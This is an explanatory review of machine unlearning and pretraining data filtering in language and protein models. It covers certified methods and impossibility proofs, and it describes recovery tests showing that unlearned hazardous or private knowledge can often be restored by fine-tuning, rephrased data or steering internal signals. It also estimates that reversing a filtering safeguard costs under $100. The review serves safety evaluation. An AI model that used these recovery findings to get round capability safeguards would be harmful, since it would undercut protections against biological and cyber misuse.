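Retraining from scratch without the forget set proves removal, because the result is itself a reference model, but the developer has to repeat all of pretraining. A developer who plans ahead can avoid this by splitting the data into parts, training a separate component on each, and retraining only the components that saw the forget set. This gives the same guarantee as full retraining, but *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that the method can't be applied to a model that wasn't built for it.

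Pretraining data filtering also produces a reference model, but only for the documents that the filter caught.

The alternative is a certified algorithm, which changes the existing weights and comes with a proof that ε and δ stay below stated values. A typical one works out how far the forget set could have moved the weights, corrects for most of that shift, and adds enough random noise to hide the rest. *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists the inputs as the original model, the full training data and the retained data.

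The proof usually assumes that the loss, the error that training reduces, is strongly convex, meaning it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Removing a few examples then moves the lowest point a short distance that the developer can calculate. Methods with this assumption are still improving, and *Variance-Reduced (ε, δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients* (2026), for example, proves faster convergence for strongly convex problems. But a language model's loss has many valleys, and removing a few examples could send training into a different one. Sarmasarkar and colleagues count only a handful of recent methods with certificates for such losses.

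They also checked whether certificates match what happens in practice, using small image and text models. Their auditor trained a model on a random selection from a pool of candidate batches, ran the unlearning procedure on that selection, and tried to guess from the finished model which batches had been in it. Guesses that beat chance by enough imply a minimum value for ε. For the certified methods, this minimum was very small. For common uncertified methods, such as fine-tuning on the retain set or training the model to do worse on the forget set, it often exceeded 50 or 60. Since e^50 is about 5 × 10^21, those methods had not really removed the data. The low figures for certified methods are weaker evidence and can't prove removal, because a better auditor might have found higher values.

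Even a valid proof only bounds how a procedure behaves on a dataset across its random runs, so inspecting the finished weights alone can't confirm it. A training log may not be enough to confirm it either. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay, 2026) cites a theorem that a dishonest developer could present a log in which different data produce exactly the same sequence of weights. The theorem assumes the forger can draw unlimited samples, so it shows that forgery is possible but not that it takes little computation.

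The proof also does not limit what the model can do. Bogen and colleagues stress that a user can supply the missing information in a prompt, and the model may then behave as if it had never lost that information.

### When the forget set is not enough

Many practical methods for language models use only the trained model and the forget set, not the full training data. They push the model away from the forget set. In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove that there are deletion requests no such method can meet.

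Their simplest example can be put in terms of exam marks. A program learns the pass mark from a list of passing scores by returning the lowest one. One class has passing scores of 50, 55 and 90, and another has 50, 80 and 90, so the program returns 50 for both. If the student who scored 50 is then deleted, retraining would give 55 for the first class and 80 for the second. But an unlearning procedure that is given only the model (50) and the forget set (50) has the same information in both cases, so it must treat them the same way.

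It could randomize, returning 55 with probability p and 80 otherwise. For the first class, the reference model never returns 80, so the first inequality requires δ to be at least 1 − p. For the second class, the reference model never returns 55, so the same inequality requires δ to be at least p. To satisfy both, δ must be at least a half, whatever ε is, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

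Radić and colleagues prove a general version in which the procedure may add noise, as long as the noise doesn't swamp the model. They show that for the hard-margin support vector machine, a classic method of separating two groups of points, no finite ε works for every dataset and request, even when the request concerns a single example.

Storing more information can avoid this problem, and a model that kept its entire dataset could handle any deletion request. For the pass-mark program, Radić and colleagues show that supporting the deletion of up to m examples requires storing on the order of m times as much information as ordinary training keeps. This is awkward for privacy, because a model designed to support deletion may have to memorise more before a request arrives. But the theorem concerns the worst case, so a method may still succeed on particular requests. They also leave open whether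 the theorem applies to large modern models.

There is some evidence of a related problem in language models. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion weights on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure to each. The results diverged within a few steps, and the drop in the models' scores on school mathematics problems varied by more than 20% depending on the order. They also prove that two simple linear models trained on the same data in opposite orders drift apart exponentially as unlearning continues, so at most one can stay close to a given reference model.

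That argument assumes that both models share one reference model. If the reference had to follow the same order of training as the original, each model would have its own target, and the proof would no longer rule out success. Neither impossibility result covers methods that use retained data. Li and colleagues' method uses a retain set, so neither result applies to it, but that doesn't give the method a certificate.

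### Three hard cases

Some privacy laws let a person ask a developer to delete their record. Removal is well defined once the developer has decided which documents count as the record. That decision is easy for a database entry but harder for photographs. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the set should include family pictures or pictures with the person only in the background.

Leaving a person's data out of training answers the objection that a company used it without consent, but it may not prevent the model from exposing private facts about them. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has never seen a person's data but infers their health status from a few details in a prompt, because it has learned from data about similar people. Alkhatib and colleagues prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a guarantee that it won't reveal private facts about them to one that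 never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. They propose certifying outputs directly, for example that a system emits a user's private information at most 1% of the time.

For a copyrighted book, the developer can at least identify the text. But the data will also contain quotations, reviews, plot summaries and fan fiction. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that if the remaining, authorised data contains the same information, a correctly treated model should still be able to use it. By that standard, a model could discuss the plot of a Harry Potter novel even after the novel itself had been perfectly removed. That might satisfy an author who objected to the unlicensed use of the text, but it would not satisfy one who wanted to stop the model from producing imitations, which removal may not do. Bogen and colleagues show that an image model trained only on openly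 licensed pictures can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because people had licensed their own holiday photographs of him.

Knowledge of a pathogen is the hardest case. A developer can leave a list of papers out of the training data, and removal is well defined for that list. But Bogen and colleagues argue that knowing how to make something toxic is a pattern spread across many documents, and that deletion can only target the documents. Triantafillou and colleagues class removing dangerous knowledge as concept unlearning, which assumes that a full set of examples exists. Yoon and colleagues disagree, saying that a lower WMDP score measures suppression and that the boundary is a policy choice, such as whether the model should lose only the instructions for a weapon or the relevant chemistry too. Each position is tenable for some targets. A full set of examples is plausible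 for the published work on one obscure organism, but much less so for laboratory skill in general.

People worried about biological weapons care about what a model will help someone do, not whether it was trained on a particular paper, and a reference model that never saw the paper might work out its contents from general biology. A guarantee on outputs addresses this concern more directly, but Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that such guarantees can fail when an attacker's questions differ from those used to calibrate them. A guarantee about an open-weight model's outputs also doesn't cover a fine-tuned copy. A developer who had provably removed 500 papers on a pathogen would still have to test how much the model could help someone and how much it could learn.

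## Suppression: what recovery tests find after unlearning

Few developers can afford to train a reference model for comparison with an unlearned language model. They usually have a low test score instead, and can't tell from it whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed, and so still recoverable from the weights.

Researchers try to tell suppression from removal with recovery tests, in which they treat the model further, usually by fine-tuning it, and see whether the score comes back. This works only if the treatment couldn't have taught the model the answers. The sentences from the Harry Potter novels that Lynch and colleagues used may have done so. If answers return after training on data that doesn't contain them, they must have still been in the weights after unlearning.

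### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) starts from a strict idea of what it means for a model to lose a fact. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 and the training data reflected that, a model that had lost the founding date would still end up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training.

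Nobody can run that comparison on a real model, so the researchers built a test around facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated 20th-century events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, retrained the model on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth (157 questions). Because the retrained facts don't reveal the held-out ones, a higher score on the held-out questions has to come from knowledge that unlearning left behind. They repeated the test with exam questions from unrelated subjects and with a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed.

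They tried three unlearning methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B: RMU (published by Li and colleagues with WMDP), training the model to do worse on the forget set, and training it on wrong answers. They looked at versions that had lost no more than 5% of their score on other material. Retraining brought each one's held-out score back to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining.

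That ratio overstates recovery a little, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 80%, a ratio of 88% would mean a score of about 70%, but a model that knew nothing and guessed among four options would have a ratio of 31%. Measured from the guessing level, the recovery in this example is 83%. Deeb and Roger also reported the best score from a range of training runs, which raises the figure slightly. Neither issue changes the conclusion that most of the knowledge was still there.

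They also tried the test on a case where they knew the right result. They taught a model randomly generated birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning by changing only the second half, so the knowledge had to still be there. The unlearning cut accuracy on the targeted birthdays from 98% to 35%, and their test brought it back to 83%.

A failed recovery proves less than a successful one, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The design also can't test a capability such as coding, because nobody can divide coding into skills that don't help with one another. For hacking or laboratory work, it can test the facts that the capability draws on, but not the capability itself.

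### Giving the same training to a model that never learned

A more direct way to rule out new learning is to put a reference model through the same treatment. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025; revised January 2026) did this with image classifiers small enough to train from scratch.

In the main experiment, the forget set was 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes, out of 50,000 training images. The pictures had to be unusual because a classifier recognises typical ones without having trained on them. A reference model, trained from scratch without the 500 pictures, classified just under half of them correctly. Several unlearning methods reduced the original model's accuracy on those pictures to about the same level, so by score alone they matched the reference model.

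Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the models further on the retain set, which contained none of the 500 pictures. The accuracy of several unlearned models on the forgotten pictures rose from about 50% to nearly 100%, while the reference model's accuracy did not change.

Both kinds of model got the same extra training, so if the retained pictures had helped with unusual aeroplanes, the reference model would have improved too. The relevant difference was that the unlearned models had once trained on the 500 pictures, so the extra 50 points must come from what remained of that training.

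A different recovery test might have missed the remaining knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues note that rounding a model's weights to fewer digits has brought back unlearned knowledge in language models, but did not do so in their classifiers.

For language models, researchers can use invented facts to create a reference model by fine-tuning, which takes less compute than training one from scratch. The TOFU benchmark has 4,000 questions and answers on 200 fictitious authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on all of them, apply unlearning to the data on some of the authors, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the others.

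*Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) reports recovery tests of this kind on a Llama model with one billion weights. The table shows extraction strength, which is high when the model can complete an answer it was trained to forget from a short opening. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on the forget set. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) has the same aim but treats the original answers as ones to avoid.

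| Model | General ability after unlearning | Extraction strength after unlearning | After further training on retained data | After further training on retained and forgotten data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.596 | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.071 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.199 | 0.086 | 0.284 | 0.401 |
| NPO | 0.487 | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.331 |
| RMU | 0.561 | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.742 |

The reference model's score hardly changed, even when the extra training included the forgotten answers, so that amount of training was too small to teach them. The same amount raised the RMU model's score from 0.105 to 0.742. Before the recovery test, RMU had looked like the best of the three methods because it had done the least damage to general ability.

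On a model with three billion weights, RMU reached only 0.123 after training on retained data, but 0.755 when the data also included the forgotten answers. A developer who had trained only on the retained data would have thought the unlearning fairly durable.

### Which harmless data brings knowledge back

Customers who fine-tune a model may unintentionally restore knowledge it had unlearned. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends more on whether the new data resembles the forgotten material in sentence form than on whether it shares a topic. Earlier researchers had concluded that a shared topic was the main factor.

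Yoon and colleagues applied unlearning to ten of TOFU's authors, then tried to recover the authors' full names by training on two sets of harmless data. One set contained other facts about the same authors, such as birthplaces and genres. The other asked for full names in nearly the same words as the forgotten questions, but about different authors. Under gradient ascent, after enough unlearning, training on the first set recovered none of the names, even though they appeared in it. A little training on the second set brought them back. The reference model produced none of the names at any stage with either set, so the recovered names came from the unlearned model's weights.

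Yoon and colleagues argue that unlearning mostly suppresses a sentence pattern. Many of the forgotten answers open with a version of "The full name of the author is", so training against them lowers the probability of those shared words more than that of the names. Training on similar sentences restores the opening, and the name follows. When the researchers unlearned several paraphrases of each question for 50 or more steps, this training no longer brought the names back, and the model kept more of its other knowledge.

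The earlier evidence that topic matters most came from comparisons in which the on-topic sets were larger, so the models had received more training on them. With equal training, the on-topic advantage largely disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, training on placeholder Latin text recovered about as much as training on passages about Harry. That recovery score measures word overlap with the original model's answers, and a damaged model could raise it just by writing normal sentences again. The test with authors' names is better evidence, because an answer counted only if it contained the exact name.

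If sentence form matters this much, filtering fine-tuning data by topic is weak protection. A company that sells fine-tuning can reject data about a forbidden subject, but it can hardly reject every harmless question that is phrased similarly.

### Evidence from inside the model

A recovery test covers only the treatments someone tried, so some researchers look for leftover knowledge in the signals that pass between a model's layers as it processes text.

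Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, use the original model to measure what knowledge is left in the unlearned one. They run a forgotten question and its answer through the unlearned model, copy the signals at one layer into the original model, and measure u, the fall in the original model's log-probability for the right answer. They repeat this with signals from a reference model to get b, the fall expected when the knowledge is absent. The share erased at that layer is u/b, limited to between 0 and 1. The score for a question is the average of these shares across layers, with more weight on layers where b is larger.

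In one case the right answer was "historical fiction", and unlearning had trained the model to prefer saying that it didn't know. At one layer b was 1.299 and u was 0.299, so about 23% of the knowledge was gone. The score over all layers was 0.209. A simpler measure, which decodes the unlearned model's signals directly into words, gave 0.801 for the same question. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to a change in how the model encodes the answer. The original model's remaining layers can still decode the answer after such a change, but a fixed decoder can't.

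The score was checked on 30 models that had trained on the forgotten facts and 30 that had not. If you pick one model at random from each group, the one that had not trained on the facts gets the higher score about 97% of the time. A low score is therefore good evidence of suppression, but a high score is harder to interpret because scores are capped at 1, so a model that has lost the facts can score the same as one that unlearning has badly damaged. All the tests used short answers about TOFU's fictitious authors. They show what the original model can do with the leftover signals, but not how hard it would be to make the unlearned model use them.

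Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated the TOFU benchmark into four more languages. A model that had learned the facts in English scored 93 on English questions. Unlearning in English cut that score by 90 points, but unlearning the same facts in Chinese cut it by only 7. Unlearning mainly altered the models' later layers and left the early layers, which the languages share, largely intact.

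Xiang and colleagues then measured the direction in which unlearning had shifted a model's internal signals, and reversed that shift while the model answered questions. This recovered about 50% of the unlearned knowledge in a Qwen model and 90% in a Gemma model, across languages and without retraining. A single direction can hardly contain the separate answers, so they must have come from the weights, which is strong evidence that unlearning had suppressed the knowledge. The experiment is weak evidence about how hard recovery would be for an outsider, because finding the direction requires a copy of the model from before the unlearning, and anyone who has that copy has no need to recover anything.

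In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) look for a sign of knowledge that doesn't require a reference model. They compare a model's signals for a question about a subject with its signals for the same question without the identifying names. Across many questions, the differences should point in similar directions if the model has knowledge of the subject and scatter if it doesn't. In ten models, all nine of their measures separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors.

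Telling a world-famous subject from one that doesn't exist is an easy test. After unlearning, the best of the measures correlated at about 0.5 with how well the knowledge came back when testers put examples in the prompt, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation in rank. Peleg and colleagues also found that the direction of the relationship depended on the recovery method. A developer might use these measures to decide which models to test first, but not to show that a model has lost its knowledge.

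### Three levels or a continuum

Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) sort these outcomes into three levels in their survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*. Behavioural suppression means the model stops expressing the knowledge. Representation-level attenuation means unlearning has weakened the knowledge inside the model. True forgetting is their name for removal. They conclude that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting.

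The top level has a definition, but it still comes in degrees because a developer has to choose ε and δ. The other two levels have no obvious border between them. Lee and colleagues picked the best version of each of eight unlearning methods, and these versions scored 0.25, 0.52, 0.62, 0.67, 0.69, 0.74, 0.82 and 0.87. Apart from the lowest, the scores look like a continuum. Lee and colleagues suggest 0.77 as the threshold for calling a model erased, because it best separates models that trained on the facts from models that didn't, but nothing changes abruptly at that value.

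The averages also hide differences between question types and between facts. One model that had learned to answer "I don't know" scored 0.624 on yes-or-no questions and below 0.05 on every other type. Models that had never seen half of the forget set scored about 0.5, as expected if the unseen facts counted as erased and the rest as intact. An intermediate score can therefore mean that all the knowledge is weaker, or that some of it is gone and the rest is untouched.

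A single continuum is also too simple, because different tests rank the methods differently. The method with the highest patching score, 0.87, scored only 0.09 on tests of whether an outsider can tell that the model once trained on the forgotten data, where 1 matches the reference model. The RMU model with three billion weights would look nearly clean or badly suppressed depending on which data a tester used for retraining. A level therefore summarizes the tests a model has passed so far.

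Shankar and colleagues also rank the levels by how much protection they give. They hold that behavioural suppression is enough to stop a model from reciting copyrighted text, but that hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting. Deeb and Roger accept that making the knowledge hard enough to access may be sufficient for safety, though they think removing it probably gives better assurance. Even true forgetting wouldn't stop someone who can fine-tune the model, because a reference model can still learn the material.

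### Facts inserted for the experiment

Most of these tests on language models used TOFU, whose facts researchers insert by fine-tuning and then try to unlearn. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (October 2026), Chew, Lu and colleagues warned that success at unlearning such facts may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining. They tested models that take both pictures and text, comparing real faces and landmarks with invented ones they had added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning treatment, performance collapsed almost at once on the invented ones but declined much more slowly on the real ones.

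They also give a theoretical reason. If fine-tuning added the knowledge, restoring the earlier weights removes it without harming anything else. For knowledge learned in pretraining, there are no such earlier weights to restore. Under their assumptions, unlearning pretrained knowledge always removes some other knowledge too, and the minimum loss of other knowledge grows roughly with the square of the required drop in the target score.

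Deeb and Roger had found a similar gap in recovery. On the invented birthdays, retraining brought models unlearned with two of the three methods back to less than 35% of the original model's score, compared with at least 88% for pretrained facts. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have left very little knowledge of the birthdays in the model. Recovery was high for the third method, RMU, even on the birthdays.

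The warning therefore mainly weakens claims that a method resists recovery. If invented facts are easier to unlearn than knowledge from pretraining and still come back, that knowledge probably will too. But a method that prevents recovery of facts about invented authors may not do so for virology.

Chew and colleagues also tested nine methods on real concepts, using pictures and questions not used in the unlearning. On one Qwen model, RMU cut accuracy on one type of question with pictures from 89% to 2%, but accuracy on the text-only version fell only from 86% to 84%. The model had stopped answering questions about the things in the photographs, but it could still answer text questions about them without any retraining.

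### Methods built to resist recovery

Damaging a model overall is an easy way to make it resist recovery. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports recovery tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The versions made with RMU and a variant of it regained 27 and 30 percentage points, averaged over the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. Some other versions regained little, but their general behaviour had collapsed. A claim that an unlearned model resists recovery therefore needs to include a measure of its general ability.

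Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that the classifiers that recovered most easily had weights close to those of the original model, so they designed methods that push the weights further away. One example is adding random noise to all the weights, then repairing the damage with retained data. The two methods that moved the weights furthest resisted recovery much better than earlier methods. An existing technique designed to resist tampering in language models added no protection on these classifiers. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new images.

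Chen and colleagues object that distance is a poor guide, since random damage also moves weights a long way. They argue that which weights move matters more. Fine-tuning can change a weight only if the new data activates the weight's input, so an edit to weights that retained data barely uses should survive training on retained data. Their method sets such weights to zero. In the one-billion-weight model, the strongest version's score rose only from 0.055 to 0.104 after training on retained and forgotten data, not far above the reference model's 0.071. Its general ability after unlearning was 0.384, more than a third below the reference model's 0.596. A gentler version kept a general ability of 0.494, but its score on the recovery test rose to 0.201.

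They also applied the method to WMDP's cybersecurity questions, in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights. The score fell from 58.3% to 42.9%. The reduction persisted after further training on retained data, the only treatment they tried, but the resulting score of 41.7% was still about 17 points above guessing. The method also lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge by 12 points.

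Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, guessed that retraining on some forgotten facts restores others because unlearning adds one shared mechanism that inhibits them all, and retraining on any part switches it off for the rest. They split the forget set into groups and unlearned them in stages, so that each stage would create its own inhibitor. In a toy classification task, retraining on the second group brought accuracy on the first back to 93% after ordinary unlearning, but only to 30% after layered unlearning. Even with the layered method, retraining on the first group restored accuracy on the second to 96%.

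The layered version of RMU showed the same one-way protection on language models. When Qian and colleagues retrained on plain text rather than multiple-choice questions, they recovered about ten more points on average in the protected direction. The results fit the idea of shared inhibitors, but the protection depends on which part of the material an attacker has.

Two papers from November 2026 report stronger resistance to small amounts of retraining. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), NPO lowered the WMDP-Bio score of a model with seven billion weights to 26%, about the level of guessing, and fine-tuning on 60 examples raised it to 63%. With the paper's added protection, the score after the same fine-tuning was 36%. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how each training step adjusts the weights. One version stayed close to the reference model throughout fine-tuning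 on a tenth of the forget set. Judged as removal, that is the best result here, but only for that amount of fine-tuning and that measure.

Recovery is harder to interpret when the test fine-tunes the model on more of the forgotten data. *BLADE* (2026) describes a method that left almost no sign of the forgotten TOFU facts in a model's answers, according to an AI judge. The method performed worse after the model was fine-tuned on the whole forget set, but this fine-tuning supplies the missing facts, so some of the recovery would have happened in a reference model too.

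The results of a recovery test also depend on how hard the testers try. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful material to make fine-tuning less effective. They tried a wider range of training runs than they had for the other methods, and the protected model scored as well on the held-out questions as the original did after fine-tuning.

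## Filtering the training data: what it costs to restore the capability

Unlearning has to undo what a model has already learned, and recovery tests usually show that some of it remains. Pretraining data filtering avoids this problem because a model can't retain documents it never saw, so filtering is the method with the strongest claim to removing a capability. But a model that never learned something may still be able to learn it later, and Stephen Casper's "no basis" remark in the University of Oxford's press statement doesn't make that distinction.

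Fine-tuning a filtered model should take more data and more computing, because the model has to learn the subject instead of bringing out knowledge already in its weights. Several teams have measured how much. They usually judge recovery against the score of an unfiltered model trained in otherwise the same way.

### What the filter takes out

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026), EleutherAI trained 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, one on all the training data and the others on filtered versions. The filter first searches every document for about 6,000 terms typical of papers on hazardous biology. If a document contains two or more, a small classifier model either keeps or drops it. The strict version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. Even the most computationally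 demanding version added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

In a test on labelled documents, the word list flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but around half of what it flagged was harmless. EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little, and saw no overall damage to the models' other abilities.

The effect on WMDP-Bio depended on the format of the questions. When the model rated each of the four answers separately, strict filtering lowered its score from 36% to 24%, about the level of guessing. When the model saw all four answers together, the same filtering lowered its score from 43% to 35%, removing about two fifths of its margin over guessing.

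The answer to a multiple-choice question can sometimes be guessed from the options. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the full benchmark, so EleutherAI dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The 35% comes from the remaining questions. It could reflect clues that the screening missed, or biology that the model learned from permitted documents.

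The unfiltered model was also relatively weak. It scored 53% on the full benchmark, while other open-weight models of similar size scored between 61% and 72%. A filter that reduces a weak model's score to the level of guessing might not do the same for a stronger model.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

EleutherAI first fine-tuned the filtered models on general text unrelated to biology, and their scores didn't change. The same fine-tuning quickly raised the scores of models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal signals when it processes hazardous text. Circuit breaking had therefore only suppressed the knowledge. The filtered models showed no sign of suppression in this test.

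EleutherAI then fine-tuned the models on papers about the filtered subject, chosen by experts and closely matched to the exam questions. The run lasted 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and covered about 300 million tokens. None of the ten earlier studies that EleutherAI lists had gone beyond 3,000 steps. The circuit-broken models returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small part of the run.

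At the end of the run, EleutherAI still found the filtered models "noticeably worse" than the unfiltered one. It plots the scores but doesn't state what share of the lost capability the filtered models had regained. EleutherAI also gave the unfiltered model the same fine-tuning, which sets a higher bar for an attacker. A filtered model could reach the unfiltered model's original score and still count as tamper-resistant if the unfiltered model had since risen above that score.

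Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the same run very differently. They treat the 10,000 steps as the amount of fine-tuning needed to recover the lost performance, and estimate that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Some of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, which also took part in EleutherAI's study.

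Maiwald and colleagues base their estimate on EleutherAI's remark that its fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two processors. They read this as the total for four runs, which makes a single run about 10 processor-hours, or $50. If each run took 17 hours, the cost would be $170. A rough calculation supports the lower figure. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, so this run needed about 1.3 × 10^19 operations. That takes roughly 10 processor-hours at the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume for their own experiments. EleutherAI used about twenty times as much computing on the most computationally demanding version of its filter.

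The $50 covers the whole run, though, and according to EleutherAI, the filtered models still fell short of the unfiltered one afterward. Whether they fully recovered the capability depends on whether their scores are compared with the unfiltered model's score before or after fine-tuning.

EleutherAI prefers to describe filtering as more than ten times as resistant as the best methods applied after training. This is compatible with the $50 figure, because ten times a very small cost is still small. EleutherAI makes much the same point in its discussion, calling 10,000 steps "not a very large amount" of fine-tuning and noting that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more.

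EleutherAI puts more weight on the cost of data. Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 on the WMDP questions and datasets, and EleutherAI suggests that good fine-tuning data might cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars. That is plausible for knowledge that few people have written down, but it is probably too high for this experiment, since the $200,000 also paid for exam questions and other subjects. EleutherAI acknowledges that nobody has worked out how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has the data.

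### Whether missing knowledge slows relearning

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model with no knowledge of a subject does not necessarily take longer to learn it than one with some knowledge. How fast a model learns depends on how its outputs change when training changes its weights, and that can be independent of what it knows. The paper gives an example of a model that carries no information about the excluded material but responds to training exactly as before. In a special case, one training step restores everything.

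The paper then reports a test on EleutherAI's own models. During fine-tuning, the unfiltered model typically took 125 updates to get 60% of its training examples right, and the strictly filtered one took 150. Rescaling slowed the unfiltered model to 225 updates and sped up the filtered one to 125, the same number the unfiltered model had needed before rescaling. Rescaling changes how a model responds to training without teaching it any biology, so the original gap of 25 updates may have had little to do with missing knowledge.

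This is a serious objection to treating slow relearning as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge. It is weaker against EleutherAI's main result, because it is based on how fast the models fit their training examples over a few hundred updates, while EleutherAI measured exam scores over 10,000 updates. A model can fit its examples without learning the subject. But a developer who wants to claim that a model resists relearning now has to show that a tester couldn't remove that resistance by rescaling the weights.

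### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A filtered model can also use the missing knowledge without further training if the prompt supplies it. EleutherAI wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each question once on its own and once with the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstract, but came close to the unfiltered model when they had it.

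The test's design partly explains that result. EleutherAI asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract, so the test mainly shows that filtered models can still find answers in a text they are given. It doesn't cover planning laboratory work from a pile of papers, which would be much harder. EleutherAI also points out that someone who can search for the right passage could read it without the model. Still, people now routinely connect models to search tools, so anyone who bases a claim on a filtered model's exam score needs to specify that the model took the exam without documents.

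Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it fail even with the abstract in the prompt. The combination blocks answers drawn from either the model's training or the prompt, but after fine-tuning, every version that EleutherAI tested could answer from the abstract. The ability to answer from supplied text could be useful to a company that keeps its weights private, since the company could give trusted users a database of the filtered material and everyone else only the filtered model.

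### Filtering words instead of documents

Dropping whole documents is crude because a single document can mix hazardous and harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained a classifier to flag individual tokens for filtering. With masking, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so they filtered out medicine instead and tried to keep biology.

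The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but kept most of their biology knowledge. Rathi and Radford's main result is that token removal caused a "7000× compute slowdown" in medicine, compared with about 30× for document filtering.

The slowdown figure measures how far the filtered model is behind unfiltered models at predicting medical text. Rathi and Radford trained a series of unfiltered models of increasing size and recorded how well each predicted medical text. They then used these results to find how much computing an unfiltered model would need, starting from scratch, to predict medical text as badly as the filtered one. If the filtered model took 7,000 hours to train, the figure means that an unfiltered model would do equally well on medical text after one hour. It doesn't show how fast the filtered model could catch up if someone trained it on medical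 text.

The exact figure of 7,000 is also uncertain. If training data grew in proportion to model size, as is standard, the largest model used about 870 times as much computing as the smallest. A 7,000-fold gap is outside that range, so the figure probably depends on extending the curve to models smaller than any that were trained.

Rathi and Radford ran a separate recovery test, in which they fine-tuned each model on medical text until it predicted such text as well as the unfiltered model. Among the largest models, the one treated with RMU, Li and colleagues' unlearning method, needed the fewest tokens. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many, the masked model 3 times as many and the model with tokens removed 13 times as many. Recovery therefore took about 9 times as many tokens after token removal as after document filtering, while the difference in the slowdown figures was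 more than 200-fold.

The factor of 1.5 is also far smaller than the factor of more than ten that EleutherAI reported for document filtering over methods applied after training. The two teams used different subjects, model sizes and unlearning methods. They also used different measures, and a model may learn to predict medical prose long before it can answer exam questions. Filtering consistently outperformed unlearning, but these results don't support a single figure for its advantage.

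### What recovery cost in protein models

The most complete measurements of what it takes to restore a filtered capability come from a different kind of model, the protein language model. It is trained on proteins written as strings of letters, one per amino acid, and learns to fill in hidden letters. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, which mutations will damage a protein. Developers usually publish the weights, and some leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard.

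Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. The drop in performance was greater for larger models, because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins as they got larger. For predicting the effects of mutations in viruses, the drop was statistically significant only in the two largest models.

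The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the excluded proteins. They counted performance on a measure as recovered when the filtered model reached the unfiltered model's score. Because they scored the models only at intervals, each figure is a range from one check to the next. The table gives the computing in exaFLOPs (units of 10^18 arithmetic operations) and in dollars, at their assumed price of $4 per processor-hour. The figures for filling in letters are for the group of viral proteins that took the most computing to recover.

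| Model size (weights) | Filling in hidden letters | Predicting mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | under 0.04 (under $1) | under 0.15 (under $1) |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 (about $1) | under 0.15 (under $1) |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 (about $14–15) | 0.6–1.2 (about $2–4) |
| 3 billion | 14–24 ($47–79) | 4.8–7.1 (about $16–23) |

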